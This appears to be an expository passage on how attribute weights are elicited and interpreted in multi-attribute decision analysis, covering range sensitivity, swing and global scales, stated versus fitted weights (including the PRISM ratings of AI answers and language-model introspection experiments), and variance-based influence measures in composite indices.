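Only House 1 costs £220,000. If its seller cuts the price to £180,000, the value of the swing in cost falls from 1.00 to 0.50, because the buyer cares more about a pound saved at high prices than at low ones. The values of the other swings stay the same.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule. If the value of an attribute's range changes by a factor T, its weight w should become

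w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

Here T is 0.5 and w is 0.377, so w′ is 0.233. The ratio of the weight on cost to each of the other weights halves, but the weight itself falls by less than half because the weights must still add up to 1. Cost drops from first place to a tie for second, although the buyer's preferences have not changed.

As with the pool of answers, keeping the old weights after rescaling can reverse a ranking. House 3 is a cheap house in Zone C with 700 square feet and no character. After rescaling, it would beat House 2 by 53 to 46 with the old weights, but House 2 stays ahead by 57 to 44 with the corrected ones.

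### Experiments on range sensitivity

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people follow this rule. They had 24 psychology students weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant. The students used the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART), which Ward Edwards published in 1977. They gave 10 points to the least important attribute and scored the others as multiples of it. The experimenters then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute and had the students repeat both tasks. Break-ins, for example, ran from 0 to 20 a year in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The experimenters instructed the students to take ranges into account.

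Four students could not follow the procedure. The other 20 gave 40 responses, moving the weight in the right direction in 19, moving it in the wrong direction in 16 and leaving it unchanged in five. Only one response was correct in size. But the required changes were small, typically 5–15% of the original weight, so random variation between the two rounds could have hidden some sensitivity. The errors also rarely affected the decision, since the student's revised weights and the correct weights gave different best options in only three of the 40 cases.

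Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt then ran a much simpler test with 69 other students. Three cars differed only in gas mileage and weight. They supplied all the values and said that mileage, which ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon, was twice as important as weight, giving importance weights of 0.667 and 0.333. They then doubled the mileage of every car, which should change the importance weights to 0.8 and 0.2. Of the 34 students who were simply asked whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the correct answer. The other 35 received instructions implying that a change was necessary. Among those who gave usable new weights, twice as many moved them in the wrong direction as in the right one, though Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that the wording confused them.

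The "correct" answer also depends on the experimenters' assumption that each extra mile per gallon is worth the same. Raising fuel economy from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 667 gallons over 10,000 miles, while raising it from 20 to 60 saves only 333. A student who ignored the supplied values and thought about fuel bills would have had good reason to lower the weight on mileage.

Later experiments found that people adjust weights only partially when attribute ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if the weights do not respond and 1 if they respond fully. Their values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, according to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, which collects results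 from several such studies. The bias toward too little adjustment was smaller for weights from a regression procedure than for direct judgments of weight ratios.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of eliciting weights. Direct ratings of importance hardly responded to an attribute's range, with a sensitivity index of 0.12. The index was 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off weights. Swing weighting therefore removes much of the insensitivity to range, but a good deal remains. Fischer's explanation for the difference between methods is that people pay more attention to ranges when a task makes them compare an amount of one attribute with an amount of another.

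People may ignore the stated range because they already have one in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested this, and an experiment by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, fits the idea. Five of their six studies found no sensitivity to ranges. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that respondents could not connect to anything they knew, so they had only the stated range to rely on.

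### Why weighting methods disagree

Sensitivity to ranges is only one test of a weighting method. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. The participants used ratio judgments, swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out, in which people put a price on a change in each attribute.

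Trade-off weights did worst on internal consistency, which measures how well a person's rankings agree with the same person's numbers. Yet trade-offs did best on range sensitivity in Fischer's experiments. The ratio and swing methods were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with other methods. Pricing out agreed least with the others but came closest to weights from managers at the Department of Energy. Borcherding and colleagues took this result as a reason to doubt the ratio and swing methods. But the managers may have had different values from the participants, so agreement with them is a weak test of accuracy. Borcherding and colleagues mainly recommended making trade-off answers more consistent through careful interviewing and using them together with pricing out.

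Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, trace much of the disagreement to the numbers each method encourages people to use. In their online experiment, 407 participants, most of them students, named three jobs relevant to them, chose two to five attributes, and weighted those attributes using five methods. One was the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare attributes in pairs using phrases that each stand for a ratio. "Strongly more important", for example, means a ratio of 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on an alternative scale. Participants chose this phrase about equally often on both scales, in 22% and 18% of comparisons. As a result, the average ratio between the two most important attributes was almost 4 on the usual scale and a little over 2 on the alternative. Direct ratings, swing weighting and trade-offs gave average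 ratios of about 1.2 to 1.6.

In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen concludes that people mostly use the numbers to express an order. SMART starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points, while swing weighting starts by giving the most important one 100. Someone might therefore give four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points in SMART, but 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The order is the same, but the ratio of the highest weight to the lowest is 7 in SMART and about 1.4 in swing weighting. Pöyhönen proposes that using numbers this way also contributes to range insensitivity, because a person who writes 100, 90 and 80 whatever the ranges are will change the weights only when the order changes.

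Despite these differences in weights, all the methods ranked the same job first for 69% of participants. A set of stated weights can thus be good enough for making a choice even when the individual weights are unreliable.

### From SMART to SMARTS

In 1978, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt saw two ways to deal with range insensitivity. Analysts could stop using the word "importance" and ask people to compare changes in value. Or they could let people judge importance without reference to the options at hand, and use scales wide enough to cover any plausible option.

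Edwards eventually changed the question used to obtain weights. In a 1994 paper that Parnell and Trainor quote, Edwards and Hutton Barron wrote that SMART had ignored the range in its weights and was therefore "not intellectually acceptable". Their revised method, SMARTS, keeps the rest of SMART but obtains the weights from swings. This corrects the question, but Fischer's index of 0.62 suggests that people's answers to swing questions would still adjust too little to the range.

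The same paper introduced SMARTER, for people who can rank swings but find it hard to score them. With n attributes, the weight on the one ranked i-th is

wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

With four attributes, the weights are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. SMARTER needs only the kind of information that people actually give, if Pöyhönen is right. But its weights don't respond to a change in range until the order of the swings changes, and then they jump. SMARTER can also change the decision. With the house buyer's original ranking, it puts House 3 ahead of House 2 by 64 to 61, whereas the buyer's own scores favored House 2. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's data, SMARTER and swing weighting picked the same best job for 77% of participants.

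### The swing weight matrix

Parnell and Trainor found that their students would say they understood swing weights and then go back to rating importance. Their alternative, the swing weight matrix, sorts attributes into columns by importance and into rows by how much the options vary on them. An attribute must have a larger weight than any other that is lower on one dimension and no higher on the other. Within those limits, the analyst can set the weights by swing weighting or another method.

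The US Army used the matrix in 2005 to weight 40 attributes of about 100 bases when deciding which to close. The analysts defined importance as how hard it would be for the Army to change an attribute. Land for maneuvering heavy vehicles got a weight of 100, and facilities for urban combat training got 10. A senior decision maker objected that urban training was critical to the war on terror, but accepted the weight after hearing that the Army could buy such a facility for another base. The matrix helped because it recorded the reason for each weight, so others could examine it.

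The matrix is less successful at getting the size of the adjustment right. In the Army's column of highest importance, the weights were 100 for large variation, 90 for moderate and 75 for small. If weights should be proportional to the value of the range, the 75 is correct only if a small variation is worth three quarters of a large one. An attribute's range could also halve without moving the attribute to another row, and its weight would then stay the same. Naming variation explicitly does not ensure that people understand it. One of Parnell and Trainor's colleagues reported, "You explain it, they seem to get it, and they forget."

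### Local and global scales

Monat argues that analysts should stop trying to make people adjust their importance weights, and recommends using fixed weights with global scales instead. A global scale has fixed anchors, which are the levels a person would call terrible and excellent based on experience, imagination or aspiration. A local scale is a min–max scale over the options at hand.

In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best of the three on everything except price, and the Cavalier beats the Saturn only on price. On local scales, the $200 difference takes up the whole price scale, and the Cavalier wins with 7.0 against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. If the buyer adjusts the weights with an index of 0.62, the Cavalier still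 beats the Accord, by 5.07 to 4.94. Full adjustment would reduce the weight on price to 0.18, and the Accord would win easily.

Under Monat's approach, the buyer keeps the weight of 0.7 but says which prices deserve a 0 and a 10. If those prices are $20,000 and $12,000, the three cars score between 4.9 and 5.1 on price. With all four attributes on global scales, the Accord scores highest, at about 5.5, compared with 5.0 for the Saturn and 4.9 for the Cavalier. By the rescaling argument, a global scale and a fully adjusted local one can express the same preferences, so the dispute is about which numbers people can supply accurately.

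Monat tested this with 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using similar cars priced from $22,900 to $23,100. With global scales and importance weights, the Saturn scored higher than the Cavalier for every participant. With local scales and swing weights, the Cavalier scored higher for 14% of them. These participants had given the $200 swing in price a median weight of 0.33, compared with 0.11 among the rest. Results were similar in an experiment with televisions, but the methods differed little in one with guitars. This is good evidence that some people answer a swing question as if it were about price in general.

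It is much weaker evidence that the global weights were accurate. Monat chose cases where local scales were likely to fail, and decided in advance which ranking was right. On the average participant's price scale, which ran from $18,000 to $31,000, a saving of $100 was worth less than a tenth of a point. The Cavalier could rank above the Saturn only for someone who weighted price more than 13 times as heavily as style. Almost any plausible weights would therefore have produced the ranking Monat had judged right.

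The fixed weight also depends on a range that varies from person to person. Participants named worst prices from $22,000 to $60,000. If the best price is $18,000 and the weight on price stays fixed, moving the worst price from $31,000 to $60,000 cuts the value of each dollar by more than two thirds. Monat believes that people judge importance with their own global range in mind, which would make the weight and the range match, but acknowledges that this needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat replies that they never asked people for the extremes of a global scale. Global scales also go out of date. One of Monat's colleagues thought 40 cents a gallon was a terrible price for gasoline in 1973, but by 2009 the colleague's terrible price had risen to $4.00.

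Wide scales have another drawback when the options differ little. Fischer defended local scales because such options may look indistinguishable on a wide one. This doesn't matter for price, since a computer can calculate a difference of 0.08 points exactly. But if someone rates the clarity of several good answers in whole points from 0 to 10, they may all get an 8. Clarity then has no effect on the choice, even if it is the main way in which the answers differ. A local scale makes the rater look for those differences. Monat accepts a version of this point and considers scales that cover every conceivable value to be of little use.

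Analysts can also combine the two approaches by fixing a wide scale and then asking a swing question about it. Morton describes scales that put 0 at a "neutral" level and 100 at a "good" one, and cites an application in which the analysts designed the swings so that the weights would match the decision makers' sense of importance. Monat objects that using swing weights with global scales seems to count the range twice. This objection seems mistaken, because the scale sets the two levels the weight refers to, and the swing question measures how much the step between them is worth.

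### Ranges and fitted weights

Weights fitted to choices adjust to the range of each attribute, so nobody has to estimate how much a change in range matters. Suppose the team removes every answer with a correctness below 2 from the larger pool in the running example, and the range of length stays the same. If the judge's trade-offs and consistency are also unchanged, a new fit with both attributes rescaled from 0 to 1 will lower the weight on correctness from 4.8 to about 2.4 and leave the weight on length at about 4.0.

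This works only if the judge's trade-offs do not depend on the range. In von Nitzsch and Weber's experiment, even the regression weights adjusted to the range less than they should have. This would happen if people gave each unit of an attribute more weight when its range was narrow. A team that changes its pool of answers should therefore refit the weights and check whether the weight per point has changed.

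People who read the weights can still ignore the range. Someone who remembers that correctness had the larger weight might keep saying it matters more than length after the weak answers are gone. Most of Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's students made the same mistake when they left the weight on mileage unchanged. Naming the swing, as Morton advises, makes the range harder to ignore, as in "2.4 for going from 2 to 4 in correctness".

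## Fitted weights compared with what people say matters

An analyst can check the weights a person states by fitting weights to that person's choices and comparing the two. In most experiments the two sets agree only partly, so it is somewhat risky to read a fitted weight as a priority. A gap between them can have several causes.

### Which attribute people call more important

Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2013), in *A careful look at the importance of criteria and weights*, asked participants which of two criteria was more important and then had them choose between pairs of options. The researchers fitted a linear value function to each participant's first ten choices and used it to predict the rest. They looked for a general scaling rule that would give the larger weight to the criterion the participant called more important. They also compared the fitted weights with weights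 that participants supplied directly. They concluded there was reason to doubt both that the size of a weight reflects importance and that people can reliably supply weights without estimation.

The rule for choosing scales has to be general because an analyst can always find units that make the weights agree with one person's statement. But suppose two people would both trade 300 words for a point of correctness, and only one of them says correctness is more important than length. Any rule that gives them both the same scales also gives them the same relative weights, so it must be wrong about one of them.

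In *Judgments of importance revisited* (Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius, 2019), participants compared the importance of four apartment attributes in pairs, then chose between pairs of apartments. Their judgments of importance matched an attribute's "impact", an idea from a 1990 paper by Goldstein, better than they matched its weight. The best measure of impact was the attribute's weight from the Analytic Hierarchy Process times its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the first pool of answers, this coefficient is 0.17 for correctness and 0.40 for length, so someone with weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on length would give both an impact of about 0.12.

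Some of this agreement may come from the method itself, since the Analytic Hierarchy Process normally derives its weights from pairwise judgments of importance. The coefficient of variation also depends on where a scale starts. Scoring correctness from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4 would lower it from 0.17 to 0.125. The result also seems to conflict with Fischer's finding that importance ratings hardly change with an attribute's range. Both findings could be true if people already have a range in mind, such as the spread of rents in their city.

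### Policy capturing

Psychologists have long compared stated and fitted weights using policy capturing, in which respondents rate a series of invented cases and researchers fit a regression to the ratings. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* treats the resulting coefficients as the relative importance of the attributes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) and Reilly and Doherty (1992) as evidence that people's insight into their own weights is real but partial, and depends on how researchers measure it.

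Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, estimated how much of the gap between stated and fitted weights comes from measurement. In their first study, 191 people made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools with seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The correlation between stated and fitted weights across participants, averaged over the seven attributes, was 0.52. When simulated choosers followed the participants' stated weights exactly and went through the same survey and fitting procedure, the average was 0.79, so even perfect self-knowledge would not have given a correlation of 1.

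The rest of the gap, from 0.79 down to 0.52, may still overstate how little people know about their own priorities. The simulated choosers never made mistakes and always added up weighted attributes. A real parent who knows their own priorities may make mistakes because they are tired by the twelfth choice, or may reject every school below some graduation rate before considering anything else. Across the four studies, the average correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the stated weights predicted a different choice from the fitted ones in 16–21% of decisions.

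Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found closer agreement. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films with nine attributes each, then reported their weights and how they had chosen. The researchers fitted several decision rules to each person's choices, including rules that use a single attribute. Only 40% of participants used graded weights in a linear sum. Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s probably mischaracterized people's awareness because they assumed that everyone chose this way.

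The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 excluding these participants. Participants were also more accurate than outside observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accuracy. This suggests participants knew something about their own weights that they could not have inferred from the choices alone.

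These correlations aren't directly comparable with those for schools. Cash and Oppenheimer compared different people's weights on the same attribute, while Morris and colleagues compared one person's weights on different attributes. Someone can do well on the second test just by knowing which attributes nearly everyone cares about. Neither correlation measures whether people report their trade-off rates accurately. If a person's fitted weights are 60, 40 and 10 and they report 80, 60 and 30, the correlation is perfect, but the ratio of the first weight to the last is 6 in the fitted weights and about 2.7 in the reported ones.

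### The PRISM study

In these experiments, the researchers chose the attributes and showed them to the participants. With written answers, researchers have to measure the attributes themselves. Chen and colleagues did this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. They analyzed 1,396 participants, who had rated the importance of seven attributes of AI answers from 0 to 100. The participants then held a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 rated answers.

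Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were proxies for the attributes in the survey, and five, including length, had no counterpart there. They regressed the ratings on all twelve, comparing answers within a conversation and controlling for the model and the order of display. The table shows ten of the features. Each weight is in rating points per within-conversation standard deviation, and the last column shows how strongly the proxy was associated with participants' ratings of the attribute in the answer they chose.

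| Feature | Attribute it stands for | Mean stated importance | Fitted weight | Association with perceived attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | None | – | 5.56 | – |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | 89.6 | 3.69 | 0.01 |
| Lists and headings | None | – | 1.93 | – |
| Coherence | Fluency | 86.8 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Values | 54.2 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
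| Viewpoint markers | Diversity of views | 76.0 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Caution markers | Safety | 80.5 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Lexical diversity | Creativity | 69.8 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Informational density | Factuality | 88.7 | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Refusal or AI-disclaimer language | None | – | −2.14 | – |

If the fitted weights were priorities, they would mean that people mainly want long answers, don't care about safety and slightly dislike facts. Survey respondents said almost the opposite about safety and facts, and they weren't asked about length.

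These weights are averages over everyone, so they don't show whether people who give an attribute higher priority than others do also give it more weight. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each attribute vary with its stated importance, relative to the participant's other importance ratings. They measured each attribute in three ways: the text proxy, the combination of all twelve features that best predicted how people perceived the attribute, and a profile of how other participants had rated answers from the same model on that attribute.

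When one fit included the text proxies, the combined features, and the profiles, a stated priority one standard deviation higher was associated with an average change of 0.00 points in the weight on the text proxies (standard error 0.09). The weight was 0.33 points higher on the combined features and 0.85 points higher on the profiles (standard error 0.23). Stated priorities therefore corresponded to what people rewarded, as long as each attribute was measured by other people's perceptions.

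If some models are better at everything, the profiles could measure only general quality, and the profiles for different attributes do have a mean correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. But when Chen and colleagues removed the common part, the remaining differences still gave a positive result of 0.29. In a fit with the profiles alone, matching each priority to its own attribute gave 0.93, while pairing priorities with the wrong attributes gave an average of −0.06. The result therefore seems partly specific to the attributes. However, it still reflects a model's reputation with other raters rather than the particular answer, and averaging over many raters makes the profiles much less noisy than the combined features. The difference between 0.85 and 0.33 was not statistically clear.

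Participants' written feedback predicted the weight they gave length better than their priorities did. That weight was 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation increase in requests for shorter answers in their other conversations. Adding their relative priorities did not detectably improve the prediction. A developer who wants to know how much a user values brevity would probably learn more by asking about length than by asking how much the user cares about factuality.

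### What a poor proxy does to a weight

The caution-marker feature, which has a weight of 0.05, is the logarithm of one plus the number of phrases such as "be careful", "risk" and "seek professional help" in an answer. Its association with perceived safety was −0.01, so it contained almost no information about whether readers found the answer safe. Its low weight therefore does not show that people are indifferent to safety.

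A simple case shows what this does to the weight. Suppose an improvement of one standard deviation in safety adds b points to a rating, and the team cannot observe safety. It uses a proxy that has a correlation of r with safety and is unrelated to anything else that affects the ratings. The fitted weight on one standard deviation of the proxy is then

fitted weight = b × r

Suppose the weight people put on safety, b, is 6, slightly more than the weight on length in PRISM. The fitted weight on a proxy for safety is then 4.8 if r = 0.8, 0.6 if r = 0.1, and −0.06 if r = −0.01. The PRISM estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.16, so it is consistent both with a population that cares about safety more than length and with one that doesn't care about safety at all. Collecting more ratings would not help, because it would only make the estimate of b × r more precise.

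Caution phrases may also affect readers directly. Someone may like an answer for being safe and dislike it for lecturing. These effects can cancel, leaving a weight near zero even though both preferences are real.

The better measures suggest that people care about safety. When the producing model's profile was used as a proxy for the attribute, participants who gave safety a higher priority gave it more weight, by 0.88 points (standard error 0.27). Perceived safety also had the highest mean of the seven attributes among the chosen answers, at 85.1 out of 100. If most of the available answers were safe, safety would have varied little between them even if it had been measured perfectly, as in the earlier example of harmless answers.

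Length has the reverse problem. A computer can count words exactly, so measurement error doesn't reduce the weight on length, and that weight can also include the effects of attributes that the other features measure badly. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, with an association of 0.09 in each case. Some of the 5.56 points could therefore be a reward for information, which the density of numbers and capitalized words failed to capture. A difference in weight between a well-measured attribute and a badly measured one partly reflects how well each was measured.

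### Why stated and fitted weights disagree

Poor insight into one's own judgments is unlikely to be the main reason for the zero on text proxies. If it were, the gap between fitted and stated weights should persist even with good measures of each attribute, but in PRISM it narrowed as the measures moved closer to what people perceived. The participants who chose homes also reported their weights accurately. Poor insight may still explain part of the gap in the school studies, where the attributes were plain numbers on the screen.

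People may also have insight into one stage of a judgment and little into another. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favorite answer. These ratings had an association of 0.55 with how well participants thought the answer did on that attribute, but only 0.03 with the text proxy for it. A person can know that they picked an answer because it seemed informative without knowing that its length made it seem so. The 0.55 may be inflated, though, because participants gave both sets of ratings together and in similar words.

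The fitted weights also varied with context. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. The weight on relevance was 1.43 points lower in controversial conversations. A single importance rating for all conversations can't match a weight that varies this much, even if participants know themselves well.

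The remaining explanation is that each participant supplied too few ratings. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length has an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, in units of each person's spread of ratings. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. But when they randomly split each person's conversations in half and fitted weights to each half, the correlation between the halves was only 0.02, averaged over the features. In simulations where people differed by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. Six conversations are therefore far too few to estimate one person's weight, even though people differ.

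Having too few ratings per person makes individual weights hard to use. Adding a person's own fitted weights to a model that treated everyone alike did not detectably improve its ranking of new answers, while a more flexible model with no personal information ordered 1.11 percentage points more pairs correctly. But the shortage of ratings can't explain why people's stated priorities failed to predict their weights on text proxies, because that test pools all the participants. Noise in each person's weights makes the average effect less precise but doesn't pull it toward zero.

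### Language models with known weights

Nobody knows the true weights behind human judgments, so when a person's stated weights differ from the fitted ones, researchers can't tell which are wrong. They can avoid this problem by training a language model to choose according to weights they have set.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, compared fitted weights with stated ones in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights from −100 to 100 on five attributes. They trained the models on 50 choices per chooser without showing them the weights. Logistic fits to the models' later choices gave weights that correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate sessions, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the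 fitted weights. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the weights, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what a typical buyer wants.

Training on correct reports for half of the choosers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with weights the researchers had not instilled. For new choosers, where the models relied on what they had already learned about such a person's preferences, the correlations rose from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.70.

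Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose internals researchers can examine. Partway through training on choices, a model with 32 billion parameters followed the intended weights well (correlation 0.82), but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights fitted to its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report its weights. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their weights, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

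Stated weights can match fitted weights poorly even when the fitted weights are fairly accurate. At the earlier stage, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices followed weights that the researchers knew, and the fit recovered those weights fairly well, but the model's reports of them were wrong. The later stage shows that accurate reports are also possible, so a mismatch in another system reflects that system and its training.

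These experiments provide less evidence about whether fitted weights can be trusted elsewhere, because their design removes most of the usual problems. The attributes are exact numbers in the prompt, they vary independently, and the intended rule is linear. Atkinson and colleagues also divided each attribute by a fixed range, so each weight measures the value of a full swing across that range. The request for a report showed two options, such as two hotels, but did not state the ranges. A model that reported how much the difference between those two hotels mattered would have scored badly, even if it had described that decision correctly.

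Models without such training are also only partly accurate about their own weights. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* had language models choose between options with four attributes and name the attribute that mattered most. A model fitted to these choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the named attribute had the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time. The 61% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because often only one or two attributes favor the chosen option. If attribute levels are drawn evenly, naming one of these at random would match roughly half the time. The language models did avoid irrelevant attributes, naming the symmetry of a drug's packaging in only 0.3% of cases.

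An accurate report does not show that a model inspected its own decision process. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the models in the condo experiment may have stored knowledge about themselves during training and repeated it when asked. The source of a correct report matters little at first to someone who only wants to know the weights. It could matter if further training changes the model's choices, because the model might keep repeating a stored description that is out of date.

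## Correlated attributes and shares of variance

In the experiments with invented choosers, the attributes varied independently, which made their effects easy to separate. The attributes of real answers tend to be correlated. Longer answers are often more complete, and correct ones are often clearer. An attribute's share of the variation in scores then depends on its correlations with the other attributes, as well as its weight and spread. Even standardized attributes with equal weights can have very unequal influence.

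### Effective weights and the correlation ratio

In the first pool of answers, where one standard deviation adds 0.6 for correctness and 0.8 for length, the earlier shares of 36% and 64% assumed no correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score rises from 1 to

0.36 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.48

The extra 0.48 exists only because the two attributes rise together, so there is no obvious way to assign it to either one. The effective weight gives half of it to each:

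effective weight of attribute i = cov(wᵢxᵢ, V) / var(V)

This is (0.36 + 0.24) / 1.48, or 41%, for correctness and 59% for length. Paruolo and colleagues trace the measure to Julian Stanley and Marilyn Wang's work on test scores in the late 1960s.

Effective weights always add up to 100%, but they can be negative. If longer answers tended to be less correct, with a correlation of −0.8, correctness would have an effective weight of −10% and length one of 110%. Each point of correctness would still add 1.2 to the judge's score, but the more correct answers would tend to score slightly lower because they would usually be shorter.

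Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number cannot be a piece of the variance. They prefer the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson described in 1905:

Sᵢ = var(E[V | xᵢ]) / var(V)

To calculate the correlation ratio Sᵢ, an analyst averages the scores of options that share a level of attribute i, then finds what fraction of the total variance lies between these averages. If the averages lie on a straight line, Sᵢ is the squared correlation between the attribute and the score. If they don't, Sᵢ also captures the curved relationship, which a squared correlation can miss. When the correlation between correctness and length is 0.5, Sᵢ is 0.68 for correctness and 0.82 for length. These add up to about 1.5 because both include the variation that the two attributes share, so correlation ratios are not shares of the total variance.

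Paruolo and colleagues interpret Sᵢ as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one could fix the attribute. Fixing correctness here must mean selecting answers that are equally correct, which also makes their lengths more alike. Editing answers until they are equally correct may leave their lengths unchanged, and could reduce the variance by a different amount.

### The dean's index

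To illustrate the problem, Paruolo and colleagues describe a university dean who scores faculty members on publications, teaching and administrative work, and gives each criterion a weight of one third.

In their first version, the three indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the total is 7/9, or 0.78, for publications and 1/9, or 0.11, for each of the others. (The preprint prints 1/63 instead of 1/9, and so makes teaching 1/49 as important as publications instead of 1/7. This must be a slip, since the squared correlations of uncorrelated indicators with their weighted sum have to add up to 1.)

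The dean can fix this by standardizing the indicators. But suppose teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to both. The sum of the three indicators has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. Its covariance is 1 with publications and 1.7 with each of the others. Its squared correlation is therefore 1/4.4, or 0.227, with publications and 1.7²/4.4, or 0.657, with each of the others. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a professor complaining that teaching counts about three times as much as research.

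The size of the gap depends on the measure. Effective weights are 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others, a ratio of 1.7. The complaint is wrong about trade-offs, since one more standard deviation of publications raises the index by the same amount as one more of teaching. A professor who wants a better score has no reason to neglect research, unless better teaching also brings better administrative work. The correlation does affect which colleagues end up at the top of the list, who will mostly be people good at both teaching and administration.

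### Stated and actual influence in published indices

Paruolo and colleagues calculated correlation ratios for six published indices of countries and universities.

| Index | Stated weights | Correlation ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.33 each for life expectancy and income, 0.22 for literacy, 0.11 for school enrollment | 0.78 to 0.84 for all four |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | One third for each of three components | 0.84 to 0.90 |
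| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 0.10 or 0.20 for each of six indicators | 0.65 to 0.88 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | 0.40 for academics' opinions, 0.20 for the teacher–student ratio (among others) | 0.81 and 0.21 |
| Index of African Governance | 0.20 for each of five components | 0.76 for the rule of law, 0.50 to 0.63 for the rest |
| Sustainable Society Index | Equal for "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" | 0.64 and 0.06 |

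In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrollment has a third of the weight of income but almost the same correlation ratio. The four components correlate at 0.70 to 0.81 with each other, so countries rank in much the same order on each. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index has the opposite problem, with some correlations between components as low as −0.62, so countries that do well on one component often do badly on another.

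Part of the mismatch comes from how it is measured. Paruolo and colleagues compare the ratio of two correlation ratios with the ratio of the two weights. But if standardized attributes are uncorrelated, weights of 2 and 1 give correlation ratios of 4 to 1, because variance depends on the square of the weight. An index with unequal weights will therefore show a mismatch even when its attributes are uncorrelated. This does not explain the largest mismatch, which occurs in the Sustainable Society Index, because its two components have equal weights.

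### Working backward from the intended influence

An index maker could start from the intended influence and solve for the weights. Paruolo and colleagues' formula multiplies the inverse of the attributes' covariance matrix by the attributes' intended correlations with the total. For the dean's standardized indicators, equal influence requires weights of 0.46 on publications and 0.27 on each of the other two. Each indicator's squared correlation with the total is then 0.46.

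Often, though, no set of positive weights achieves the target. Take two standardized attributes with a correlation of 0.8, and give the second a weight of zero. The total is then just the first attribute, but the second still has a squared correlation of 0.64 with it. Any positive weight would raise the second attribute's influence, so making it less than 64% as important as the first requires a negative weight. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights needed to reach the target for the five indices that use weighted sums, and four of them needed negative weights. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where the two components with equal stated weights would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

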